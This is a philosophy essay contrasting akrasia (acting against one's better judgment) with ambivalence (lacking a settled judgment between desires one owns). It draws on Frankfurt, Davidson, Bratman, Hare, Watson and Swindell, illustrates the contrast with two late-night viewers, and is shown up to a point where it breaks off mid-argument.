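# Weakness of Will and Ambivalence: Two Forms of Inner Conflict

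## Two people who are torn, and the terms needed to describe them

On the usual philosophical account, a person is weak-willed when she freely does one thing while judging that something else would be better. A person is ambivalent when options or desires pull her in opposite directions, she counts both sides as her own, and she has not settled between them. People in either condition often say they feel torn, and an observer may be unable to tell which condition they are in.

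Two invented cases illustrate the difference. At eleven at night, Nadia finishes an episode of a television series. She judges it best to stop there and sleep, but she plays the next episode. Tomas finishes the same episode and also plays the next one. He would like to sleep too, but the late hours are his only free time, and he has never settled whether to spend them on sleep or on the things he enjoys. Both wishes seem to him to be his own. Nadia and Tomas behave the same way, but if asked whether they were doing what they thought best, she would honestly say no and he would honestly say that he didn't know.

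### Desires, reasons, judgments and intentions

Nadia and Tomas have the same kinds of desires, since each wants to sleep and each wants to watch. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the word "wants" conveys little. Someone may want to do something yet feel nothing at the prospect, be unaware of wanting it, or strongly prefer to do something else. Saying that Nadia wants to sleep therefore leaves open how strong the desire is and whether it will play any part in what she does. Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. In that sense Nadia and Tomas have the same will at eleven o'clock, since the desire to watch moves them both.

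A judgment about what is best is a different kind of state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a person's "better judgment" is her judgment about which of her options is better overall. It need not be wise or correct. Even if Nadia would only lie awake until one, her better judgment still favours stopping, because she has compared the two options and concluded that stopping is better. Tappolet, in her encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*, notes that the judgment and the action have to be simultaneous, since otherwise the person may have changed her mind. If Nadia decides at eleven that one more episode is worth a tired morning, she is doing what she now thinks best, however much she regrets it at seven.

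Tomas has no judgment of this kind about his evenings. He has plenty of reasons, and it is easy to mistake a reason for a judgment. The Stanford entry describes Julie, who knowingly picks the more expensive of two options, such as a week in Paris over a week in Peoria. Her choice is not puzzling, because cost is only one reason to choose Peoria, and she thinks the other considerations outweigh it. Nadia's choice is puzzling because she ranks her option lower after taking everything into account.

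Donald Davidson, whose 1970 definition of acting against one's better judgment is the starting point for most later writers, gave one-sided assessments their own form: in light of consideration *r*, option *a* is better than option *b*. Suppose Tomas has to get up at half past six and will have no other free hour until Saturday. In light of the alarm, sleeping is better, and in light of the missing free time, watching is better. He can accept both statements without contradiction because each ranks the options relative to only one consideration. He could not consistently hold that each option is better than the other overall. Neither one-sided statement entails an overall ranking, and in general neither gives him sufficient grounds for one. He would have to weigh the considerations together, and he may go for years without doing so, or try and fail. Nadia could have exactly the same reasons,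 but she has drawn a conclusion from hers.

Nadia and Tomas may therefore use the same sentence differently. When Nadia says "I really should be asleep," she may be stating her conclusion, while Tomas may be giving just one of the entries on his list.

Finally, an intention is a commitment to do something, and it can differ from both what a person desires and what they judge best. Nadia can judge it best to sleep without intending to turn the screen off, or she can form that intention and fail to carry it out. Frankfurt allows that a person with a settled intention to do one thing may do another because the desire supporting the intention turns out to be weaker than a rival desire. Tomas presses play on purpose, so he intends to watch the forty-minute episode, but that doesn't settle the larger question about how he spends his evenings. Some intentions are resolutions, which people form to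 hold out against inclinations they expect to feel, but Nadia's case doesn't require that she made one.

### Desires about desires

So far all the desires have been desires to do something, which Frankfurt calls first-order desires. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have a motive they lack or to be rid of one they have. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that actually moves her to act. He gives the example of a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. This isn't a second-order volition, because the physician doesn't want the craving to lead him to take the drug, and he may sensibly arrange things so that it can't. A man who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work does have a second-order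 volition. He must already want to concentrate, though that desire may not move him to act when the time comes.

Frankfurt uses two addicts to show what second-order volitions add. Both want the drug, both may also want to refrain, and both always end up taking it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to refrain to prevail. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. He can reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers which desire he wants to act on.

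The unwilling addict can sensibly say that when he gives in, he is driven by "a force other than his own", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page about the essay. Frankfurt grants that the desire to take the drug and the desire to refrain are both the addict's in the plain sense. But the addict has sided with the desire to refrain, and he treats the craving as something that happens to him. His attitude towards the desire to refrain is called identification. To identify with a desire is to count it as one's own rather than as an outside force.

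Tomas differs from both addicts. He cares which of his two wishes he acts on in the evenings, and the wanton would not. He also identifies with both the wish to rest and the wish to have some part of the day for himself, so he does not side with one against the other as the unwilling addict does. Frankfurt later used the term "ambivalence" for this kind of conflict between wishes that a person counts as her own.

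Nadia acts against her better judgment, but this does not settle whether she identifies with the desire she acts on. Her better judgment compares two things she could do, whereas identification concerns the desires behind them. The two often go together, and Nadia may think of her desire for the series much as the addict thinks of his craving. But she might equally regard it as a perfectly good desire that she should not have acted on tonight.

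Philosophers dispute how much identification explains. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his first-order ones. Replying that the person has made a "decisive commitment" just ends the series of higher-order desires at an arbitrary point. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later accepted the criticism and called his earlier notion "terribly obscure". Scanlon, rereading some twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, also noticed that their focus shifted from when a desire belongs to a person in the way that moral appraisal requires toward an ideal of psychic health. The description of Tomas assumes only that people treat some of their desires as their own and others as intrusions, and leaves open whether that attitude has any special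 authority.

### What the feeling of being torn leaves open

How the conflict feels does not distinguish Nadia from Tomas. Both may feel conflicted, and so may someone who shares Nadia's judgment, turns off the screen and goes to bed. Aristotle, in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, held that a self-controlled person must have strong bad desires, since otherwise there would be nothing admirable in resisting them. On his view, then, people who succeed in controlling themselves also struggle. Someone can also act against her better judgment without feeling conflicted. J. L. Austin, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces, describes taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert that was cut to give each diner one, and remarks that people often succumb to temptation calmly and "even with finesse".

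The difference must therefore lie in whether each person has settled which option is best. Nadia has settled this and acts against her judgment, whereas Tomas has no such judgment to act against. His pressing play does not show that he thinks it best to watch. If it did, the same reasoning would show that Nadia thinks so too, and by hypothesis she thinks the opposite.

### From Socrates to Augustine

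Socrates would have accepted that result about Nadia and rejected the hypothesis. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he takes up the popular opinion that people often know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them, as if knowledge could be dragged about like a slave. He first gets agreement that such pleasures are bad only because of the pains that follow, so that "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing. The popular explanation then becomes the absurd claim that a man does what is bad because the good overcomes him. According to Socrates, the man actually accepted a larger evil for a smaller good because he measured wrongly, as near things look bigger than distant ones. He concludes that no one who knows, or even thinks, that a better action is open to him will do the worse one when he is free to choose. Aristotle replied that this "plainly contradicts the observed facts",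 adding that the person who lacks self-control evidently does not think, before the condition comes over him, that he should act that way. He treated this lack of self-control, called akrasia in Greek, as real, and asked what sort of ignorance, if any, it involves. Some seven centuries later, Augustine's *Confessions* placed the difficulty inside the will. When the mind commands the hand, the hand moves at once, yet when the mind commands itself to will something, it meets resistance. Augustine explained that the mind does not entirely will the thing, and so does not entirely command it.

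Augustine's next chapter describes cases close to both Nadia's and Tomas's. There he argues against the Manichaeans, who inferred from two conflicting wills that a person has two minds, one good and one evil. He answers with the example of a man who takes equal delight in several good things (reading the apostle, a sober psalm, a discourse on the gospel) and whose wills conflict until he chooses one. That is roughly Tomas's situation, though Tomas need not find his two options equally attractive. A few lines later, Augustine describes a soul that prefers eternal things "out of truth" but, from habit, does not let go of temporal ones. Like Nadia, this soul fails to live by its preference. Augustine describes both cases as one soul with a divided will. For his purpose he did not need to separate them, since either is enough to show that conflict does not require two minds.

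Modern writers have used "akrasia", "incontinence" and "weakness of will" as synonyms, as Tappolet observes, and have applied all three to quite different phenomena. In the strict sense, akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against the better judgment one holds at the time. Richard Holton has argued that weakness of will is instead unreasonably abandoning a resolution. It is best to keep "weakness of will" as the general name for both failures, and to call the first "akrasia" and the second "failed resolution".

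The two cases raise several questions. Can anyone really do what Nadia seems to do, and if so, what must be true of her? Is Tomas at fault for not having made up his mind, or can a reasonable person stay as he is? If Nadia had resolved that afternoon to be asleep by eleven, would her failure lie in going against her judgment or in giving up the resolution, and which of these do people mean by weakness of will? Some people reach a judgment but still feel the pull of the rejected option as their own, so it is unclear which kind of conflict they have. If a friend wanted to help Nadia and Tomas on their own terms, would siding with Nadia's judgment be siding with Nadia, and what would count as siding with Tomas? The friend would also have to find out which kind of conflict each of them had, knowing only that they both felt torn.

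## Akrasia: acting against one's better judgment

Nadia seems to do what Davidson, in 1970, called "incontinent" action. By his definition, a person who does *b* acts incontinently if she does *b* intentionally, believes she could do something else, *a*, instead, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered. For Nadia, *b* is playing the next episode, and *a* is stopping and going to sleep.

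The requirement that she act intentionally excludes accidents and mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* describes a parent who thinks it best to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, but who sneezes so violently that an arm flies up and hits the switch. Davidson imagined a man who thinks it best not to send Margery Morningstar a valentine but sends one to Margery Eveningstar, not knowing they are the same woman. Neither is akratic, because the parent doesn't turn on the light on purpose and the man doesn't know he is writing to Margery Morningstar. Nadia, however, presses play to see what happens next, and she knows that she is doing it.

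Nadia also believes she could turn the screen off. Davidson's wording requires only this belief, so it would also cover someone who wrongly believed she could stop, though she would probably not be akratic. According to the same notes, Davidson seems to have wanted the action to be free and uncompelled as well.

Finally, Nadia judges that stopping would be better, and she still thinks so as the opening titles run. Tappolet notes that recent writers let this judgment cover practical considerations of every kind, so Nadia's case counts as akrasia even though she wrongs nobody by being tired tomorrow.

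The definition needs care with the options it compares. Heinzelmann (2020), in *Conflicting Judgments and Weakness of Will*, discusses a difficulty that Alfred Mele raised. A dieter thinks that skipping dessert is better than eating it, but that eating it and then going for a run is better still. If he eats the dessert and runs, he does what he thought best, even though he ranked skipping dessert above eating it. Heinzelmann adds a dieter who thinks it would be best to skip dinner but only requires himself to skip dessert. If he eats dinner without dessert, he meets his own standard, but the definition counts him as weak-willed. So Nadia is weak-willed only if she has no plan, such as watching and then sleeping late, that she ranks above not watching, and she doesn't regard one more episode as good enough.

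### Two principles that seem to rule it out

Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that people act this way, though he admitted that nobody could prove it. He wanted to know why so many philosophers had denied it, and he traced the denial to two principles:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *a* intentionally if she does either one intentionally.
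- **P2.** If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*.

P1 connects wanting with acting, and P2 connects judging with wanting. Both are attractive because people deliberate to decide what to do, and deliberation would be pointless if its conclusions didn't influence what they wanted or did.

Nadia judges that stopping would be better than watching, so by P2 she wants to stop more than she wants to watch. She believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she will stop if she intentionally does one of the two. But she watches, so she can't be watching intentionally, and the case as described is impossible. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list P1 and P2 alongside a third claim, that there are incontinent actions. Each of the three claims is plausible, but together they seem inconsistent.

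### One reason, all the reasons, and no "in light of"

Davidson kept all three claims. He pointed out that his definition, unlike P2, contains the phrase "all things considered", and argued that the phrase marks a different kind of judgment.

Tomas's judgment about the alarm ranks his options in light of one reason. A person can also rank options in light of several reasons, and eventually all those she considers relevant. That last ranking is her all-things-considered judgment, and it still has the form "in light of these reasons, *a* is better than *b*". An unconditional judgment drops the clause about reasons and ranks *a* above *b*. P2 concerns unconditional judgments, while the better judgment in Davidson's definition is the all-things-considered one.

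Suppose Nadia has the same reasons as Tomas, the early alarm and the lack of free time before Saturday, and the last episode also ended on a cliffhanger. Her reasoning on Davidson's account would be:

- In light of the alarm, stopping is better than watching.
- In light of the cliffhanger and the lack of free time before Saturday, watching is better than stopping.
- In light of all of these together, stopping is better than watching.
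- Watching is better than stopping.

Davidson says that Nadia never reaches the unconditional judgment that stopping is better. He also later identified intentions with unconditional judgments, and Nadia intends to watch. On Tenenbaum's account of the view in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, she therefore accepts an unconditional judgment in favour of the option that her reasons as a whole support less. P1 and P2 both hold of her, because she judges unconditionally that watching is better, wants it more, and does it.

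The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a detective to explain how someone like Nadia can accept the third line without drawing the matching conclusion. Hercule Poirot can observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it, because he may want more evidence first. In the same way, Nadia can see that her reasons taken together favour stopping without committing herself to stopping.

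Davidson can therefore call her irrational without accusing her of contradicting herself. The third and fourth lines would contradict each other only if both ranked the options unconditionally, and the third ranks them relative to her reasons. She is irrational because she breaks what he named the principle of continence, the rule that a person should "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". A judgment based on all of these reasons, unlike a judgment based on one, is enough ground for an unconditional conclusion, and Nadia doesn't draw the conclusion it supports.

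She has a reason to watch, because she wants to know how the cliffhanger turns out. But by her own reckoning she has no reason to watch rather than stop, because she has already counted the cliffhanger and found that it doesn't outweigh the rest. If someone asked her why she was watching when she thought it better to sleep, she couldn't explain it. Davidson says that such a person finds something "essentially surd" in her own behaviour, meaning something she can't make sense of. Some later writers deny that akrasia must be irrational, arguing that the better judgment may itself be mistaken.

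### Bratman's objection: Sam and the wine

Critics soon objected that Davidson's account allowed for too few kinds of akrasia. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, described a man named Sam who sits late at night with a bottle of wine, feeling low. Sam knows that another glass would be pleasant and make him feel better, but also that it would give him a bad headache and that he has an important task the next day. A friend says that Sam's reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he could have thought it best to drink. Sam answers that he didn't think that and isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

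On Davidson's account, Sam can't have reached the unconditional judgment that abstaining is best. If he had, he would want to abstain more than he wants to drink (by P2), and so he would put the glass down (by P1). A defender of Davidson could say that "it would be best to abstain" might be shorthand for a judgment relative to Sam's reasons, but nothing in the story suggests that it is. Poirot holds back from an unconditional judgment because more evidence may turn up. Sam isn't waiting for anything, and neither is Nadia, who knows she will learn nothing new about sleep or television before midnight. If the only sign that they have held back is that they go on drinking and watching, the account assumes what it was supposed to show.

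If Sam's case is possible as described, P1 and P2 can't both be true. His case threatens the claim that nobody acts against an unconditional judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson very likely believed this claim, though he never strictly committed himself to the exact wording of P1 and P2.

Which principle to reject depends on what "wants more" means. If it means feeling a stronger pull, P1 is plausible, because people often act on the stronger pull. But P2 then implies that an option's pull always matches its place in the person's ranking, and Sam's evening seems to be a counterexample. If "wants more" means ranking an option higher, P2 is almost true by definition, but P1 becomes the disputed claim that people always follow their rankings.

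Many later writers distinguish a person's conclusion about what is best from the state that settles what she will do. Heinzelmann lists several versions, including Bratman's, in which the settling state may be a different sort of judgment, perhaps of the form "I shall drink", and Mele's, in which it is a decision or an intention. Sam can then hold outright that abstaining is best and still decide to drink without contradicting himself, because deciding to drink doesn't involve judging that drinking is best. This account also matches what people in his position say more closely than Davidson's does. Nadia, for example, would deny that she thinks watching is better in any sense, and on this account she is right.

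Someone who rejects the strict connection between judgment and action can still accept a weaker one. Tappolet mentions Michael Smith's principle that a person either has some motivation to do what she judges best or is practically irrational. Nadia's case is consistent with this principle.

### Two sceptical replies

Someone who finds Davidson's original principles hard to give up can deny that cases like Sam's ever occur, as the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare did. Hare held that the whole purpose of evaluative judgments, such as "I ought to stop now", is to guide conduct. To guide conduct, a judgment must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thought that only a command addressed to oneself, such as "Let me stop now", could answer it. Anyone who accepts a judgment has to accept what it entails, so Nadia can't sincerely accept that she ought to stop without sincerely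 commanding herself to. Hare said that to accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, provided that now is the time and one is able. If Nadia is able to stop now and doesn't, it follows that she never judged that she ought to.

The last step is the most doubtful. Hare called it a tautology, but people seem to sincerely tell themselves to get up from the sofa and still stay there. He could answer, much as Augustine did, that the mind doesn't fully give a command it resists. He would then need some way to measure how wholehearted a command is other than checking whether the person obeyed it.

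Hare redescribed any reported case of akrasia in one of two ways. In the first, the person could not have done otherwise, like Medea, who in his view was helpless against the emotions driving her. In the second, the person uses "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. When she says that she ought to stop, she means that most people, or the people whose opinion counts in such matters, would say so, but she doesn't share their judgment. On this reading, Nadia can recite the usual advice about sleep but doesn't believe that sleep outweighs the next episode.

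Cases of both kinds surely exist, but Hare needs every apparent case to belong to one of them, and Austin's diner, who takes two portions of ice cream, seems to fit neither. Austin asks whether the diner loses control of himself, snatching the morsels from the dish and wolfing them down while his colleagues look on in consternation. He answers, "Not a bit of it," and nothing else about the diner suggests that he is overpowered as Medea is.

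Austin's example is less effective against the inverted-commas reply. He says only that the diner may conceivably be going against his principles, and a diner who merely knew the custom of the table would behave the same way. Sam's case is better evidence because his reasons for abstaining are his own headache and his own work the next day, and he doesn't appeal to any convention. Nadia's reason is likewise how she will feel when the alarm goes off.

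*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) points out that replies denying akrasia each replace one element of the reported experience. In these replies, the person merely behaved and did not act, or the judgment belonged to other people, or she held it earlier but had dropped it by the time she acted. All three keep action consistent with judgment, but some people who report akrasia seem to themselves to be acting, at that moment, against what they themselves think best.

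Tenenbaum concedes that philosophers have relied too readily on what people would sincerely say, since people deceive themselves and change their minds. He argues instead that akrasia best explains some behaviour. He describes a divorce lawyer with salacious stories about a famous client. The lawyer knows that gossiping could end his career and would be unfair to her, and he has kept quiet on many occasions. At a party he tells one of the stories and at once thinks it was tremendously stupid. A sceptic could say that he briefly changed his mind, but that would mean he abandoned a stable and well-supported judgment for reasons he could see were bad, then returned to it moments later, with no new information at either point. This explanation is more complicated and makes him at least as irrational as akrasia would, so Tenenbaum concludes that ascribing akrasia is more charitable. The argument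 is weaker when the original judgment was shaky, and people do sometimes revise their judgments under temptation.

Rejecting Hare's view too completely also creates a problem. Hare argued that if judging an option best has no special connection with choosing it, then choosing the worse option is no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another. Bratman made a similar point about deliberation, which would then matter to action no more than working out what it would be chic to do. Yet Sam's friend is puzzled by the drinking, and he would not be puzzled if Sam had merely picked up a stone he thought less round. An adequate account has to allow for akrasia while explaining why it looks like a failure.

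### Why the line between akrasia and compulsion stays disputed

Austin's diner is calm, but that doesn't prove he could have resisted. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that akratic people are unable to resist, at least at the time they act. He accepted that people intentionally act against their better judgment, but denied that they do so freely.

Watson, as Tappolet reports his argument, asks why someone like Nadia doesn't resist. If she chooses not to, he says, she has changed her judgment that she should stop, so she is reckless and no longer akratic. Suppose instead that she tries but makes too little effort. If she was free, she could have made enough, so we need to explain why she didn't. If she thought the effort wasn't worth it, she has again changed her mind. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she has made a different kind of mistake. With these explanations ruled out, it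 begins to look as though she was unable to resist.

Watson still wanted to distinguish weakness from compulsion. On his account, a weak person gives in to a desire that she could have resisted if she had developed the normal capacities for self-control, and she is to blame for not developing them. Even someone with those capacities could not resist a compulsive desire. On this view, Nadia's fault is that she did not develop self-control in the years before eleven o'clock. Tappolet notes that this seems to be a different failure from the one people ordinarily blame the akratic for, which in Nadia's case is what she did tonight.

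Watson's argument starts from the disputable assumption that a person who chooses not to resist must have revised her view of what is best. Anyone who accepts Bratman's case already thinks that Sam can choose to drink while judging it best to abstain. They will say that he can also choose not to resist the drink while still making that judgment, so Watson's argument is unlikely to persuade them.

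Some accounts explain akrasia by the strength of desires. Mele holds that the strength of a desire may not match how much the person values its object. For instance, a reward that seems close can move her more than its value warrants. When Nadia watches another episode despite judging that she should go to bed, the episode is one button away and the tired morning is seven hours off. Mele's account explains naturally why she watches. But the larger the gap between what moves her and what she values, the more she resembles someone in the grip of an alien force, an objection that Sarah Buss and Tenenbaum have both pressed against such accounts. Mele needs the gap to be wide enough for her to act against her judgment but narrow enough that she still acts freely, and it is hard to say where those limits lie.

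The usual way to distinguish weakness from compulsion is to ask whether the person could have resisted. In *Rational Capacities*, Smith describes the ordinary distinction between failing to exercise a rational capacity and lacking it, and credits Watson with showing how hard it is to make sense of an unexercised capacity. Nadia turned the screen off on Monday, so she can do it in general, but that doesn't settle whether she could have done it tonight, when she didn't. *Weakness and compulsion*, a reply to Watson, bases the distinction on choice, arguing that compulsive agents escape responsibility to the extent that they can't choose what they do and so can't control their actions by their choices.

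Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, distinguishes the two by why a person acts rather than by what she could have done. A compulsive person acts on a desire in order to get rid of it. A weak-willed person would, on reflection, give at least some weight to acting on the desire for another purpose. Gorman's example is a student who thinks it best to study for an exam, plans to study and wants her desire to study to prevail, but goes to a party she was looking forward to. Her wish to go to the party still reflects something about her, even though she judged it better to study. By this test, Nadia is akratic if she cares how the story continues, and compulsive if the series no longer interests her and she presses play only to quiet the urge.

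Gorman also warns that textbook examples of compulsion may not involve a conflict with the person's judgment. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps checking the oven and arrives late for a meeting may believe that she is preventing a fire that would be her fault. If so, she is doing what she thinks necessary.

If Watson is right, nobody is akratic in the strict sense, because nobody freely acts against her better judgment. But he grants that Nadia holds the judgment and intentionally acts against it. He disputes only whether she acts freely, and the comparison with Tomas doesn't depend on the answer.

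### What Nadia has and Tomas lacks

Davidson's own account threatens the comparison more directly. On this account, Nadia never concludes unconditionally that stopping is better. Like Poirot when he has not named a culprit, she doesn't seem to have settled the question. One might then say that Nadia is as unsettled as Tomas and merely has a clearer view of her reasons.

We can't tell Nadia and Tomas apart by their reasons, because both are in what Heinzelmann calls a "mild conflict". A person is in a mild conflict when she judges that in some respect she ought to do one thing, that in some respect she ought to do another, and that she can't do both. Akrasia requires such a conflict, since the akratic always sees something in favour of what she does.

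An unconditional judgment can't distinguish them either, if Davidson is right that intentions are such judgments. Tomas presses play intentionally, so on that view he too judges, at eleven o'clock, that watching is better. Heinzelmann follows Bratman in thinking that people can act without an overall judgment, for example when ambivalent or indifferent. That fits Tomas better, because he honestly says that he doesn't know what is best. The contrast holds on either view because it lies one step earlier, in the judgment that takes all the reasons together.

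This judgment must be that one option is better than the other in light of the alarm, the cliffhanger, the empty week and whatever else matters. Nadia has weighed everything she thinks relevant and concluded that it favours stopping. Tomas has the same considerations in mind but cannot say which option they favour. Davidson's critics would add that Nadia has also drawn the unconditional conclusion that stopping is better, which makes her even more different from Tomas.

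The principle of continence requires Nadia and Tomas each to do what they judge best on the basis of all their reasons. Nadia breaks it by watching, because she has judged it best not to. Tomas has not yet made such a judgment, so he cannot be breaking the principle whether he watches or goes to bed.

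## Ambivalence: having no settled judgment

To be ambivalent, Tomas must not only lack a better judgment but also want both things, in a way that makes each side of the conflict his own. Lacking a judgment is not enough. Tomas has presumably never judged whether Lisbon has better trams than Porto, for example, but that doesn't make him ambivalent about it.

### Frankfurt's two conditions

Frankfurt analyzes ambivalence in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) and *The Faintest Passion* (1992). In the later essay, he defines it as a conflict between "volitional movements or tendencies", conscious or unconscious, that meets two conditions. The tendencies must be "inherently and hence unavoidably opposed", not just opposed in the circumstances. Both must also be internal to the person's will, so that neither is an alien force acting on him.

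Ambivalence differs from temptation because both sides of the conflict are internal to the person. On Frankfurt's account, a tempted person, like the unwilling addict, has already taken a side against one of her desires. Frankfurt calls her wholehearted, his term for the opposite of ambivalent. Feldman and Hazlett (*In Defense of Ambivalence*) point out that she may still act on the desire she has rejected. An ambivalent person has taken no such side because, in Frankfurt's words, "he himself is divided".

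A person can therefore stop being ambivalent without losing either desire. Frankfurt held that the defeated desire may stay as strong as before, so long as the person becomes clear about which side he is on. His account of how a person does this changed. In the earlier essay, a person does it by deciding, as someone who has checked a sum several times decides that no more checking is needed. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes on the two essays, points out that such decisions may be inconsistent with one another. Someone might decide for one desire over a second, for the second over a third, and for the third over the first. Holton notes that by the time of *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt thought that nobody could escape ambivalence by an act of will. If so, telling Tomas to make up his mind would do little to help him.

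Tomas may not meet the requirement of inherent conflict. Ventham and Coninx, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, illustrate what it excludes with someone who wants both pistachio ice cream and lemon sorbet, when only a small cone or a lack of money prevents them from having both. Tomas's wishes seem similar, since he could watch the episode and get his sleep if his alarm went off at nine or he had a free afternoon. A strict reading of Frankfurt's definition therefore excludes him.

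*In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (Gunnarsson 2014) keeps the requirement and defines two courses of action as inherently conflicting when following one promotes certain values and following the other works against them. Gunnarsson adapts the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent goes undercover in the Mafia and comes to value the criminal life. He imagines the agent as a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends. The agent now has time for both lives, but they conflict as much as before.

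Other examples in the literature meet this standard less clearly. Ventham and Coninx describe Aoife, an academic who must move to Italy to advance in her field but deeply wants to stay near her family, friends and partner. They call her two desires unavoidably exclusive, yet the conflict would disappear if the institute in Italy opened a branch in her home town. A more forgiving test, which they take from the philosopher Justin Coates, is whether the person has to give up something deeply meaningful to her however the conflict ends. Aoife passes this test, but the ice-cream buyer doesn't. Tomas is somewhere in between, because one episode means little but how he spends his only free hours year after year may mean a good deal.

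It seems reasonable to call Tomas ambivalent and to drop the requirement that the conflict be inherent. He differs from Nadia in that he hasn't settled the matter, and that would be true whether his wishes conflicted by their nature or because of his alarm clock.

Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will, but Coates, Patricia Marino, Gunnarsson and others dispute that it is a defect, or at least that it is always one.

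### Accepting a desire and wanting to act on it

Frankfurt is less clear about what an ambivalent person has failed to do. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, argues that Frankfurt conflates two steps, identifying with a desire and willing it. A person identifies with a desire when she accepts it as one of the motives that may count in what she does. She may accept it gladly or, as Frankfurt says, in "weary resignation". She wills a desire, in Swindell's sense, when she chooses it from those she has accepted and wants it to be the one that moves her to act now.

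Swindell finds that Frankfurt describes ambivalence at both steps. In one passage the ambivalent person is "indecisive concerning whether to be for or against a certain psychic position", which suggests that he can't decide whether to accept a desire at all. Elsewhere Frankfurt advises such a person to "give up trying to have things both ways and find some coherent order". That advice only makes sense for someone who already accepts both desires but has not ranked them.

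Swindell proposes that ambivalence can arise at either step, though most of her cases belong to the step of willing. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must either kill his daughter Iphigenia or fail his ships and his men. He accepts both the wish to spare his daughter and the wish to save his men as his own, but can't decide which to act on. Her other example is a man who wants to raise children well but also wants to devote himself intensely to his career. He too regards both desires as his own but struggles to order them.

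Someone stuck at the step of identifying, by contrast, can't decide whether a desire should count for anything. Swindell's example is a wish to eat ice cream for dinner. Tomas would have this problem if he couldn't tell whether his late-night watching was a real interest or a habit he would be glad to lose. But he accepts both wishes, so his case is like those of Agamemnon and the would-be father, though much less is at stake.

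Swindell notes that what helps at one step may not help at the other. If Tomas doubted that the series mattered to him, he might try a month without it. Such a trial would help less for a man who already knows how much he values both children and work, because he needs a way to rank them.

It also weakens Frankfurt's contrast with temptation, which Swindell thinks is only partly correct. A person can be tempted by a desire that she accepts as her own. Swindell imagines someone who has nothing against ice cream for dinner, but is on a health kick and ate ice cream for dinner last night. This evening she wants her desire to be healthy to prevail. If she eats the ice cream anyway, she is weak-willed, even though she accepts the desire she acts on as her own. Nadia may be like this, so we can't distinguish her from Tomas by asking whether the desire to watch is one she accepts as her own.

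At its worst, ambivalence stops a person from deciding. Swindell calls this paralyzing ambivalence and describes Mr. X, a seventy-year-old man who is paralyzed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a car crash. He wants to live but also wants not to live in that state. His family, his physicians and an ethicist talked with him over several weeks to find out what he really wanted, but he didn't know. Swindell contrasts paralyzing ambivalence with residual ambivalence, in which a person has decided but still feels drawn to what she gave up.

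Swindell's definition of ambivalence does not include the feeling of being torn. She says this feeling typically accompanies ambivalence, but an anthropologist from Mars might have the same unresolved conflict between desires without feeling much.

### Indifference and ties

In everyday English, "I'm ambivalent about it" often means "I don't mind either way". Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, set this use aside because an ambivalent person has too much desire rather than too little. Swindell illustrates one kind of indifference with Meursault, the narrator of Camus's *The Stranger*. He wants Marie when she laughs, but when she asks whether he loves her, he says the question doesn't mean anything. Like Frankfurt's wanton, he neither endorses nor rejects his desire. Someone choosing between the beach and the park with no inclination towards either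 is indifferent in a more basic way, since he has no desires that could conflict.

A tie is easier to mistake for ambivalence, because a person may badly want two things that she ranks equally. Frankfurt explicitly excludes this case. He says it is not true that the ambivalent person prefers one alternative or the other, "nor that he likes them equally". Gunnarsson makes the same point about someone choosing between becoming a physicist and a dancer. She could conclude that physics is better, that dancing is better, or that they are equally worth pursuing. If she is ambivalent, she has reached none of these conclusions.

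Feldman and Hazlett's definition of ambivalence in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* should also require that the person has no settled judgment. On their account, a person is ambivalent about whether something should be so if she both wants it to be so and wants it not to be so, and judges neither outcome to be better. Their example is a delicious, unhealthy éclair. But a person who had thought it over and concluded that eating the éclair and leaving it were exactly equally good would also meet their definition. It is better to count her as settled, because she has answered the question and can toss a coin without worrying that she is getting anything wrong.

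Tomas might be unsure whether his own case is a tie. A standard way to find out is what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. *Hard Choices Made Harder* applies it to someone ambivalent between an adventurous skiing trip in the Alps and a relaxing trip to the beach. Adding twenty dollars to either trip doesn't make her prefer it to the other. If she had been indifferent, she would have preferred whichever trip came with the extra money.

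For Tomas, let *S* be going to sleep at eleven and *W* be watching the forty-minute episode. Now suppose the streaming service drops its advertisements, so that he can see the same episode in thirty-five minutes. Call this *W+*. It is plainly better than *W*, because he loses nothing and gets five more minutes of sleep. The reasoning then goes:

- If *S* and *W* are equally good, anything better than *W* is also better than *S*.
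- *W+* is better than *W*.
- So if *S* and *W* are equally good, *W+* is better than *S*.

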